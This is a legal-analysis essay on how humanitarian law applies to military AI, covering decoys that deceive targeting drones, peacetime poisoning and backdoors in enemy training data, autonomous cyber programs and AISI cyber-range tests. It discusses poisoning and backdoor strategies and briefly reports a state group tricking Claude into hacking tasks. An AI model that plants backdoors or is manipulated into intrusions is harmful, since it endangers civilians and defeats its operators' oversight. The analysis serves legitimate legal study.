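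In one of the hypothetical cases in CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a state learns that its missile is heading for an occupied house and steers it into an empty car park. The analysis treats the redirection as a new attack that appears to break the ban on attacking civilian objects, even though the state was trying to save the residents. Kwik applies the rule less strictly to decoys, and would have the crew assess and reduce the danger to civilians. That is sensible, but it requires either a looser idea of what an attack is directed at or a new duty for people who use decoys.

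Automation could make foreseeability harder to judge. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, summarise the lawyer Gary Corn's argument about "fog-of-war machines", his term for AI systems that deceive enemy sensors. Corn thinks existing IHL still governs them but needs careful application, because machines that deceive other machines on a large scale may cause mistaken strikes and harm civilians. If software invents a new pattern for every drone it meets, the crew may never know what any one pattern does. The crew could still learn from trials how often the patterns send fire towards people, which should be enough to make it responsible under a foreseeability test.

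### Whose civilians are in the market

A tank is often defending territory its own side holds, so the market may well be controlled by the crew's own government. This could decide whether there was an attack, because the treaty's definition covers only violence "against the adversary". According to CCDCOE, a state that redirects a missile onto people or objects under its own control has not carried out an attack, even if it did so deliberately.

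In one extreme hypothetical case, a missile is heading for a neighbourhood because the attacker relied on poor intelligence. The defending state, which thinks the missile is aimed at a military objective, hacks it and diverts it slightly to hit homes in the same neighbourhood, so that it can accuse the attacker of a war crime. CCDCOE concludes that the defender did not carry out an "attack" on its own people, but clearly violated their right to life under human rights law. By this reasoning, the British deception in the Second World War would not have been an attack either, since the homes were in England.

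If the market is in territory that the deployer controls, CCDCOE comes close to Kwik's answer. Redirecting a missile while knowing that it will have violent effects then counts as an attack, whatever the motive. In *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), the legal scholar Tsvetelina van Benthem similarly argues that sending a missile back towards the adversary is an attack.

Kwik's framework does not depend on who controls the market, which is a practical advantage because the shoppers are in the same danger either way. Under CCDCOE's reading, IHL would require the crew to assess proportionality for the enemy's civilians but not for its own. Human rights law fills much of this gap, because a state's duty to protect life extends to threats it could reasonably foresee. But tank crews are less likely to have learned human rights law than IHL.

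### Soldiers whom the software labels as medics

The crew could also wear patches that make the drone label them as civilians or medics. In some ways this is like camouflage, which is lawful. People would still see soldiers, and only the software would label them as protected. But it also resembles dressing as a medic to get close to an enemy, which is perfidy if the soldiers then kill, injure or capture someone.

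If the soldiers use the patches only to escape, they do not meet that last condition. Some lawyers call this "simple perfidy", meaning a betrayal of trust in the law that brings a military advantage but causes no death, injury or capture. Kwik considers it undesirable because it undermines IHL's protections. If the soldiers use the patches to walk past a drone and shoot its operators, they meet the condition, and the question becomes whether they deceived an "adversary" at all.

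Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, because a machine merely executes its program. He accepts that one could instead treat the machine as an extension of the deployer's will. If an operator sees the label "medic" on a screen and cancels a strike, a person has been deceived, and the argument for perfidy is stronger. The same patch might therefore be a lawful ruse against a fully autonomous drone and perfidy against one with an operator.

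That distinction fits the treaty's wording better than its purpose. The ban on perfidy helps to protect real medics, because soldiers who keep meeting false ones will stop holding their fire. Similarly, a deployer that discovers that 40 of the last 50 "medics" its drones spared were soldiers will be tempted to make the drones ignore the label. Real medics would then be in danger even if the false ones had deceived only software.

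The soldiers may not know why the patches work. They can see that drones do not shoot at them, but not whether the software has labelled them as medics, trees or nothing at all. Kwik thinks an intention to abuse the law would be easier to prove if the interfering party had deliberately sought a protected label. Article 38 separately bans improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems, even if nobody is hurt. It is uncertain whether this ban covers a patch that displays no emblem to the human eye but leads software to treat the wearer as if they were displaying one.

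### Civilians who are not there

Some autonomous weapons might hold fire when they detect too many civilians near a target. A tank crew could exploit this by displaying a pattern that makes an attacking drone's software count dozens of people around the tank. If the drone then calls off the strike, the crew has used the deployer's respect for proportionality to protect a military objective.

Using human shields does the same thing, but it puts real people at risk. Kwik's first instinct is that imaginary civilians are not human shields, because nobody is in danger. He compares the trick to spreading a false rumour that dozens of civilians live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot. But he says there are reasonable arguments for the opposite view, including that repeated tricks would teach deployers to disregard crowds, even real ones.

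The treaty's wording supports Kwik's instinct. Article 51 forbids a party to use the "presence or movements" of civilians to protect military objectives, and here no civilians are present. Parking the tank beside the real market because drones hold their fire near crowds would break that rule. If the imaginary crowd diverts the drone to another target, the crew has to consider what that target might be, just as it does with the banner.

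### What each side still owes

Even if the crew is the attacker, the deployer still has duties. CCDCOE treats the launch of a missile and its redirection by the enemy as separate attacks, so the deployer must still verify the tank as a target and estimate the harm around it before launching. Kwik adds that the deployer must make its systems resistant to interference, monitor them, and intervene if they become dangerous to civilians.

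These duties extend only to interference that the deployer could foresee and identify. A deployer that trained its drones on unchecked pictures from the internet has a much weaker excuse if someone poisoned those pictures than one whose sophisticated enemy planted a backdoor despite careful security. What is foreseeable also changes during a war. After one banner has drawn a missile into a market, the deployer can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a second. CCDCOE suggests that the duty to take feasible precautions may also require a state to secure its weapons against hacking, though states have not yet explicitly accepted this.

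If the deployer is the only attacker, the crew has fewer duties. It does not have to decide whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive in relation to the value of the tank, but it must still respect the basic rule of distinction, take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, protect civilians under its own control. The bans on perfidy, human shields and misuse of emblems also apply. Kwik thinks these rules forbid a countermeasure if it is blatantly obvious that the enemy's weapon will attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street. Constant care should also lead the crew to hang the banner on an empty warehouse if one is equally close.

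If the deployer knows that the enemy hangs banners near markets, it must allow for this when it decides where to send its drones, even if the enemy is breaking the law. If the two sides struggle for control of the same weapon until it crashes into a neighbourhood, the *Oslo Manual*'s experts thought it might be impossible to hold either side responsible. CCDCOE thinks the answer depends on the details, and that a defender bears some responsibility if it could predict that its hacking would put its own civilians at greater risk.

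If the drone only recommends the banner as a target and an officer approves the strike, the officer's approval is a third decision. Kwik's Lieber Institute article raises the questions of whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the corrupted advice and whether the interfering party could foresee that the officer would. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the interfering party often could, especially if the officer sees only a label and a score. If the officer could have opened the video and seen a piece of cloth, the deployer would share much of the responsibility.

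### Why intent is hard to prove afterwards

After the missile hits the market, both sides have obvious reasons to dispute what happened, the deployer by saying that the enemy deceived its drone and the crew by saying that the banner was an awning. The crew may have taken the banner down by then. Even if investigators find it, the banner alone would not show whether the crew meant to save the tank or to kill shoppers. Boothby himself concedes, in a passage that Kwik quotes, that the interfering party's intent is likely to be difficult to establish.

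Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique. A backdoor gives such precise control that whoever triggered it almost certainly wanted the result, but a pattern that lowers accuracy in general is much weaker evidence of intent. The surroundings would also matter. If a crew hung its banner over a busy market at noon when there was an empty warehouse next door, it would find it hard to argue that it cared about the shoppers' safety. Records of earlier tests could show which label the designers were trying to produce.

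The deployer, however, holds most of the evidence about the drone. Kwik therefore stresses that deployers should keep proper records and examine their systems after use. Some forces may not currently be able to do this. The US military, for example, could not say whether computer vision had played a part in the strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in 2024. A force in that position would struggle to show that an enemy had deceived its software.

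*AI Manual Workshop* (2026), a report by the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, records a talk by the lawyer Mun-eon Park on a further difficulty for criminal courts. Park said that intent is much harder to prove when an autonomous system has influenced the decision. The workshop contributed to a planned West Point manual on the law of AI in warfare, a project that will run into 2027.

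A test based on foreseeability should be easier to apply than one based on purpose. Investigators would have to show that the market was open and that the drone was likely to fire at the banner, but not what the crew hoped for. Kwik gives up some of this advantage by borrowing the categories "purposely", "knowingly" and "recklessly" from criminal law, which describe what a person had in mind. A crew that never looked down the street is not an attacker if the test requires actual knowledge, but it is one if it is enough that a reasonable crew would have looked. The reasonable-crew standard is better for deciding who had the attacker's duties, and a court could still require proof of actual knowledge before convicting anyone.

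Kwik's method is meant mainly for people acting in good faith who want to know their duties before they put up the banner. It will do less to expose people who lie afterwards, particularly if they poisoned the drone's training data years before the war began.

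## Tampering with an enemy's AI before a war begins

A state that wants to corrupt what an enemy's targeting software learns usually has to act before the enemy deploys the software. This often means acting in peacetime, when most of international humanitarian law does not yet apply, although the harm may come in a later war.

Suppose that in 2027 a state's saboteurs tamper with the images used to train a rival's drone. The rival puts the drone into service in 2029, the two states go to war in 2032, and the drone mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the decision to launch the drone. But Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) that harm in a later war does not bring the earlier tampering under IHL. White contrasts such tampering with contaminating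 an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has limited consequences for civilians.

Criminal law has a similar limit. Lubin (2025) points out in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, which excludes acts in peacetime. A prosecutor might argue that the crime was complete only when the missile hit the bus, but would still have to prove what the saboteurs knew about a war that was then five years away.

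The timing problem is smaller for a backdoor, because triggering it during the war is an act to which IHL applies. Poisoning that only lowers accuracy needs no second act, so nobody has an obvious occasion to weigh the danger to civilians. Once war begins, the duty of constant care arguably requires the state responsible to undo the poisoning if it can. The Article 36 duty to review new methods of warfare also applies in peacetime, but a state could call the operation intelligence work and skip the review.

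### The case for covert poisoning

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should poison the data its adversaries' military AI relies on. He reasons that poisoning is cheap to carry out but expensive to detect and repair, and that it could make rivals such as China and Russia distrust their own targeting software before any fighting starts.

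The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not openly acknowledge. The president must formally approve such an operation, and Congress must receive notice. These rules determine who in Washington may authorise poisoning, but not whether it violates international law.

Conti accepts that IHL does not bind the United States in peacetime, but would use three of its principles as policy guides:

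- Distinction would limit poisoning to military systems, such as a surveillance model that identifies military vehicles, and spare systems that support civilian infrastructure.
- Proportionality would require planners to consider indirect harm to civilians, and to design any trigger so that it works only in clearly defined military situations.
- Necessity would require a concrete military advantage. Planners should claim only that poisoning makes misidentification more likely, since they cannot guarantee it.

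The guide on proportionality works best for backdoors, whose triggers an attacker can restrict. Poisoning that lowers an AI's overall accuracy has no such trigger, and its harm is usually too remote to estimate.

Conti concedes that an enemy may keep using a damaged system, especially if it is still destructive. The attacker would then benefit from the system's delays, misfires and miscalculations. But a misfired missile could still hit civilians, and a miscalculation during a crisis could start the war. Conti discusses civilian deaths largely as a risk to America's reputation, because the enemy might blame the United States for them. Conti proposes careful targeting, ethical oversight and a prepared information campaign, but only the first two could protect people.

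### Sovereignty, intervention and the claimed legal gap

In *Attacking Big Data* (Articles of War, 2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider, without advocating it, whether the United States could lawfully poison China's AI data. They think poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter bans with few exceptions. But this depends heavily on the result. By their account, in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Data poisoning that caused an explosion in peacetime would be much harder to treat as less than a use of force.

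A second rule forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the intended outcome. Corrupting data to dictate China's policy might be coercion, but making one classifier less reliable probably would not be. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect.

That conclusion depends partly on a dispute about sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* rejects Corn and Robert Taylor's view that sovereignty is not itself a rule a state can break. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that states disagree too. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to another state's networks violates its sovereignty. Japan and most Western states see a violation only if the access causes physical damage, loss of functionality or interference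 with the work of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

A poisoned model may seem to work normally for years, so of these positions, only the French and African one clearly covers breaking into a network to poison data. That position may not cover tampering with pictures on a public website, because the saboteurs never enter the rival's network. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major AI models for as little as $60.

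States that keep the rules loose for their own spies also lose legal protection against tampering by others. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial that retrained the AI models of American, British and Australian drones in flight. Kurosaki argues that if an adversary had poisoned the shared data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling this a violation of its sovereignty or for taking countermeasures.

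According to White, the US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth concluded that data poisoning falls within a legal gap. In a 2023 post on Articles of War, she complained more broadly that the Pentagon had not updated the cyber chapter of its Law of War Manual since 2016. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) show in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* that the uncertainty continues after war begins. The manual lists planting malicious code among operations that may not be attacks, but gives little guidance on the rules for them. It allows forces to direct such operations at civilian objects when militarily necessary, but that passage mainly concerns temporary or reversible effects, and the effects of poisoning may be neither.

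### When civilians use the same data

White's main practical objection is that military and civilian developers share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data rarely stays in one system. Once a model has learned from the data, removing its effect can be extremely difficult or impossible. This weakens Conti's use of distinction, because saboteurs who target a military system don't control who else will use the data.

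Laura Dickinson notes in *Big Data and Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024) that humanitarian organisations also rely on satellite images and crowdsourced information. Suppose a university publishes a large set of satellite images, and a rival's defence contractor uses it to train a classifier that finds missile launchers, which often stand under tarpaulins. Saboteurs alter the images so that a model trained on them tends to label tarpaulins as bare ground.

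Two years later, an earthquake hits a third country. A relief agency uses a tool trained on the same images to map the survivors' 10,000 shelters, most of which are tarpaulins. Each shelter holds five people. A clean tool would find 95 per cent of the shelters and miss 2,500 people, but the poisoned one finds 70 per cent and misses 15,000. Relief workers may find many of the additional 12,500, but some will get water late or not at all.

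No war is under way, and the survivors' country has no part in the dispute, so IHL does not help them. Human rights law might, but White notes that it is hard to apply across borders and that victims may be unable to prove who altered the data. The saboteurs' state could warn the relief agency, but doing so would expose its operation to the rival. It also could not recall copies of the images that others had already downloaded.

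The saboteurs could have reduced this danger by using a backdoor that responded only to a particular pattern painted on a tarpaulin. Such a backdoor would probably never affect a relief camp, which supports Conti's advice on narrow triggers. Poisoning a dataset that the rival keeps on a closed military network would be safer still, though harder. The rival could also reduce the danger by keeping its military AI separate from commercial models, which *Mind the Gap* (2024) suggests for other reasons.

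### Whether the Martens Clause applies in peacetime

White looks for a basis for restraint in the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under its modern form, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases for which treaties have no rule. Some lawyers think the clause adds almost nothing to existing law, while others think it has binding content of its own.

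White would use the clause to ask whether the harm is foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether anyone can control or reverse the effects. The tarpaulin plan does badly on all three because relief agencies are known to hand out tarpaulins, survivors depend on the maps, and nobody can withdraw the images.

White argues that the clause can apply before a war begins, despite the objection that it belongs to the law of war. White's reasons are that the clause refers to "cases not covered" by existing rules without mentioning war, and that the International Court of Justice used it to reason about a new technology in its opinion on nuclear weapons. Even if the clause does not apply before a war, White thinks it exposes a weakness in a system where whole bodies of law start or stop applying when war breaks out.

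The objection is stronger as a matter of law. The clause protects "civilians and combatants", and Article 1 limits the Protocol to armed conflicts, so the uncovered cases are most naturally read as gaps in the rules for war. The court's opinion helps little because it mainly concerned using nuclear weapons, not secretly preparing them in peacetime. White admits that the clause would not provide precise rules or solve attribution or enforcement.

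The clause can still serve as a policy standard, and Conti uses distinction and proportionality the same way. White's three questions are more demanding, because planners would have to identify the system they want to damage and also trace where the data goes.

Lubin offers a basis for restraint that does not depend on the Martens Clause. Some moral philosophers have added *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war, to the older questions of when to go to war and how to fight. Lubin wants international law to adopt this idea, perhaps through a treaty on military AI but more often through changes in how lawyers interpret existing rules. A state would then have to consider in peacetime whether its preparations make unlawful killing more likely later.

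### Whether a less accurate enemy kills more civilians

The central moral objection to poisoning is that it may lead the enemy to kill more civilians by making its software less accurate. The rule of distinction exists to protect civilians, so poisoning can defeat the rule's purpose even if the saboteurs tampered with only a military system.

Lubin describes an imaginary drone fleet called Emberstrike, whose engineers trained it mostly on data from battles in open countryside. Over a city, it flags people repairing rooftop aerials. Lubin considers it reckless to send such a system into battle. Secretly giving a rival's drones the same defect hardly seems harmless.

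The strength of the objection depends on the kind of failure. In the hypothetical case below, software proposes 1,000 targets a month and the enemy's officers approve them all. If the software stops working, staff find 200 by hand.

| Condition of the software | Military targets struck | Civilian sites struck |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 900 | 100 |
| Disabled | 170 | 30 |
| Overlooks military targets | 500 | 100 |
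| Mislabels civilian sites as military | 700 | 300 |

Disabling the software protects both the saboteurs' forces and civilians. Making it overlook military targets protects those forces without adding civilian strikes, at least at first. Making it mislabel civilian sites as military spares 200 military targets but leads the enemy to strike 200 more civilian sites.

Poisoning could still protect civilians if the enemy noticed the errors and withdrew the software. In this example, strikes on civilian sites would then fall from 300 to 30. But poisoning would reduce the expected number below the original 100 only if the chance of immediate withdrawal were above 74 per cent. Saboteurs usually design poison to escape notice, and the better they hide it, the longer the enemy will keep using the software. Conti hopes to destroy the enemy's confidence, but for that the enemy must see at least some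 of the failures, and some of those failures may kill civilians.

The enemy's own duty to verify targets does not excuse saboteurs who hid the defect so that careful testing would miss it. The objection to such sabotage is weaker when the enemy deliberately targets civilians. If the enemy uses software to hunt down doctors, making that software less accurate could save lives, though it might also lead the enemy to kill other civilians by mistake.

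The other two options also carry risks. A commander whose software finds too few targets may lower its threshold and flag more civilians. An enemy that loses its software may turn to unguided artillery and kill more people with fewer strikes. Disabling the software is still easier to justify than secretly making it unreliable, because the enemy knows that it has lost the system and can decide what to do next. Officers who don't know their software has been poisoned continue to trust recommendations that they would otherwise reject.

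Saboteurs could also plant a backdoor in peacetime that works as an off switch, making the software report no targets when someone triggers it during a war. Before triggering it, that person could assess the danger to civilians under IHL with current information. If the rival exports its drones, an off switch that nobody triggers would do nothing in the buyer's war, but drones sabotaged to mislabel buses could kill civilians there without giving the saboteurs any military advantage.

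## Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in enemy systems

A planted off switch works only if saboteurs reached the enemy's software before the war. Once fighting has begun, a force may instead release a program that finds and exploits flaws by itself, as in the earlier example, where a program found a flaw in an air-defence battery's computer and disabled it seconds later.

An autonomous cyber capability like this does not have to use AI. Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, followed instructions its makers had written in advance. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, explain that Stuxnet needed human help to get into the plant's computers but then manipulated data there without further instructions. AI can let a program deal with computers its makers have never seen,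 which makes the program more useful but its behaviour harder to foresee.

### The duties at each step

The program works in up to five steps. It searches for a flaw, tests whether the flaw is usable, selects the systems to act on, acts on them, and then spreads or stops.

Searching an enemy network usually harms nobody. Costa Rica and Germany, for example, hold that merely entering a network and copying data is not an attack. The duty of constant care still applies, because a careless search can crash an old machine. The person who authorises the search can meet that duty by putting places such as hospitals off limits. The search should also identify what each computer does, because otherwise nobody can verify the target later.

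A force can safely test a flaw on a copy of the enemy's system in its own laboratory, and developers can give the results to the lawyers who carry out the Article 36 review. If a program finds a flaw during an operation and immediately tests it on the real computer, the test may disable that computer and so may itself be an attack. The attacker therefore has to verify the target and weigh civilian harm before the test. Some AI programs can also rewrite their own code, so the version that acts may not be the one the lawyers reviewed.

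Distinction and the duty to verify matter most when the program selects systems. It can recognise a computer's make or software, but whether the computer is a military objective depends largely on how the enemy uses it. A commander can check the use of each computer on a list beforehand. If the program picks new computers while it is running, the commander can only judge in advance whether its criteria are reliable enough.

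Before the program acts, somebody has to weigh the expected civilian harm and choose the least harmful method that would work. For the air-defence computer, this might mean blocking missile launches without disrupting its tracking of civilian flights. The program can check conditions, such as whether an airliner is nearby, but people have to decide which conditions matter and how much risk is acceptable.

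Once the program starts to spread, the attacker must be able to limit its effects and must stop it if it turns out to be hitting civilian systems. To do this, an operator must see what the program is doing and reach every copy in time. A panel of lawyers concluded that commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful (Lieber Institute, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2025). Commanders may be unable to do this at machine speed, so much of the work has to be done before the program is released.

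### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its 2026 results show how quickly the models improved.

| Month | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a company network | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
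| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges because its designers gave it strong protections and did not plant a route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were given a goal and worked out the rest by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

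The test was easier than a real operation in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

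Success in this test meant taking control of one part of the network, and a model could get a perfect score without taking into account who depends on that network. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can find and use flaws, but little evidence about whether it can tell a military computer from a civilian one.

The 15 hours also give a person time to review the main findings. Speed becomes a greater problem for human control once the program has found a flaw and can use it on many similar computers within seconds. A force could therefore let software search by itself but require a person's approval before it exploits a flaw.

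AI models' cyber capabilities are improving fast enough to make legal reviews out of date. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Newer models then exceeded that trend. AISI also warns that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, so a legal review of one version may not hold for the next. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. That difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

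Such abilities are unlikely to stay with a few states. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that these models might take longer to match the best models' latest jumps.

### What armed forces have made public

US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for jobs its staff do, such as analysing data or examining computers for intruders. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* (2026) reports that the task force has eight to ten members and the command already has 17 "agentic mission elements" that search the Pentagon's network every day. The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

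Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that people were still responsible for all risk and that no agent had been allowed to take risks on its own. In October he said that a human was in the loop for all work and that every team of agents checked in with a human team daily (MeriTalk, 2026). A board decides which tasks agents may eventually do unsupervised, Ceder reports in Military Times.

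These descriptions do not make clear how much control humans have. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that humans are "in and on the loop" when the command operates, defends and attacks, but he did not say whether an agent needs approval for each attack. The command has given no public example of an agent acting on an enemy network.

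Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check would also have to cover three months of an officer's work. This may be manageable if the agent is sorting data, since a mistake can be corrected the next day. Daily checks would be far too slow for an agent that acts on one enemy system every two seconds, which could reach 43,200 systems in a day.

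Other American projects are moving towards faster action. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that detect intruders on its own networks and respond within limits set by people. DefenseScoop reports that the solicitation requires the system to distinguish real threats from false positives and record all its actions. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes an effort by US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency to put commercial AI models on their most secret networks.

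The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says that armed forces are already using AI in cyber operations during armed conflicts, but it does not name an operation or say how much the software did by itself. The best-documented case of AI carrying out most of a cyber operation is a spying campaign outside armed conflict. Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) quotes a November 2025 report by Anthropic, which said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's model Claude into finding flaws, stealing passwords and extracting data with little human supervision.

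There is no public record of an AI system finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's military network during a war without real-time human control. It is less clear whether simpler programs that spread automatically have done so, because such programs have caused damage in countries at war.

### Whether disabling a computer is an attack

Suppose the program erases the software on the air-defence computer without damaging the hardware, and the crew can reinstall everything in six hours. If this counts as an attack, all of an attacker's duties apply. If not, the main remaining duty is constant care.

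The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 text by legal experts, calls a cyber operation an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts thought a loss of function counted as damage only if fixing it required replacing physical parts. By that standard, erasing software is not an attack in itself. The ICRC disagrees and considers an operation designed to disable a computer an attack, whether it uses physical or cyber means.

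States also disagree about what counts as an "attack". *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found that 24 states had mentioned the term's meaning in their published positions on cyber operations. Six took a narrow view based on physical harm, 12 took a broader view, and six left the question open. Most states have said nothing on the question, so the 12 are a majority only of the 18 that have taken a side.

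The official positions quoted in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* show how the views differ in practice. The table covers operations that harm no one and cause no other physical damage.

| Effect of the operation | *Tallinn Manual* majority | Israel | France | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns out a part that must be replaced | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Erases software that staff must reinstall | No | No | Attack | Attack |
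| Blocks a propaganda website for a day | No | No | No | Probably an attack |
| Copies files | No | No | No | No |

France counts a temporary loss of function as an attack if the enemy has to act to restore the system, but it does not count blocking a propaganda site, which it compares to jamming a radio broadcast. Some positions are hard to classify. New Zealand's definition of attack includes a loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states with a broad view, while Biggio and Kastelic think the phrase covers only permanent loss and classify its view as narrow.

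Israel argues that the law has always required physical damage for an act to count as an attack, which is why electronic warfare and economic sanctions as such do not. The treaty's use of the word "violence" supports this. Ireland replies that this narrow view could leave an operation that shuts down a civilian electricity or banking network outside essential rules that protect civilians. The treaty also partly supports the broader view, because Article 52 lists "neutralization" beside destruction and capture as a way to gain a military advantage from a target.

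Counting indirect physical harm narrows the gap. Israel would count cutting the power at a military airfield as an attack if this could be expected to make an aircraft crash. Several states, including Denmark and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect effects, such as the death of intensive-care patients after a power cut. Erasing the air-defence computer's software would therefore be an attack even on the narrow view if the attacker could reasonably expect airliners to collide.

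The detailed duty to find out what a target does applies only to attacks, but on the narrow view the attacker may not know whether an operation is an attack until it has found out what the target does. The duty of constant care should lead a commander to investigate the target anyway. With an autonomous program, someone has to do this before release, since the program may reach a computer before anyone knows that the computer exists. The safest policy is to treat any operation meant to disable a system as an attack. A state can do this without changing its legal position.

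### Whether data is an object

A related dispute is whether the treaty's protection of civilian "objects" covers data that a program might delete or alter. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought it did not, because data is intangible, as CCDCOE's *Military objectives* explains. The ICRC says the question is unresolved, but argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical files and tax records, would create an important gap in protection. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states with a stated position. Seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two want further study.

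Israel and Denmark, the two states that reject the idea that data is an object under the law of war, still count an operation against data as an attack if it can be expected to harm people or physical objects. Deleting a hospital's allergy records would probably qualify, because a doctor might then give a patient the wrong drug. Deleting a city's tax records or electoral roll might not, even if they took years to rebuild. The dispute matters most for data whose loss would seriously damage civilian life without injuring anyone.

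Whether software and data count as objects also affects what an attacker may target. In one of Biggio and Kastelic's scenarios, a force wants to destroy software that the enemy runs in a data centre to simulate battles. If software and data are not objects, the military objective can only be the servers or the building. If they are objects, the software itself is the objective, and damage to any civilian data nearby counts as possible incidental harm. The attacker may then have to delete only the military software, sparing the building and the civilian data, if that would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

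AI models make the classification harder. At the workshop described by the Lieber Institute, some experts distinguished data that makes a system work from the content people store in it. They put AI models in the first group and training data in the second. Under that approach, different rules might apply to deleting a hospital's diagnostic model and deleting the scans used to train it. Another approach would protect only essential data, but then someone must decide when data stops being essential. A program can't determine that from file names, so its users need a cautious rule for data they have not identified.

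### When soldiers and civilians share systems

Distinguishing military targets from civilian ones is harder in a network than in a street because soldiers and civilians often use the same systems. They may run the same software, rent space on the same company's servers or send requests to the same AI model. The ICRC warns that a technology company's infrastructure can become a military objective if armed forces use it, and that attacking it can have wide effects on civilians. Even when the infrastructure is a military objective, the attacker must consider the people who rely on it for essential services.

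Civilian computers that run the same software as military ones have the same flaws, so they look like targets. Suppose that 50,000 computers in a region have a flaw and 500 of them are military. A program that disabled every computer with the flaw would hit 99 civilian computers for each military one. If it also checked for signs of military use, and the check correctly identified 95 per cent of the military computers but wrongly identified 1 per cent of the civilian ones as military, it would disable 475 military and 495 civilian computers. Lists of suspected fighters have the same base-rate problem.

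When servers are shared, an attacker may find the right machine but be unable to disable it without affecting other customers. If an air-defence unit and a hospital use the same AI model through a company's service, shutting down the service harms both, even if their data is separate. Attacking the unit's own connection to the service would better distinguish between military and civilian users. Defenders also have duties, and the ICRC wants states to separate military systems from civilian ones as far as feasible.

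According to CCDCOE, malware permanently disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukrainian military and government agencies used some of the modems, but the operation also cut off other customers across Europe. If the owners had to replace the modems, the operation would count as an attack even under the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*.

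The spread of a program called NotPetya in June 2017 was much worse. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not recover the files. It copied itself between computers and soon reached companies outside Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

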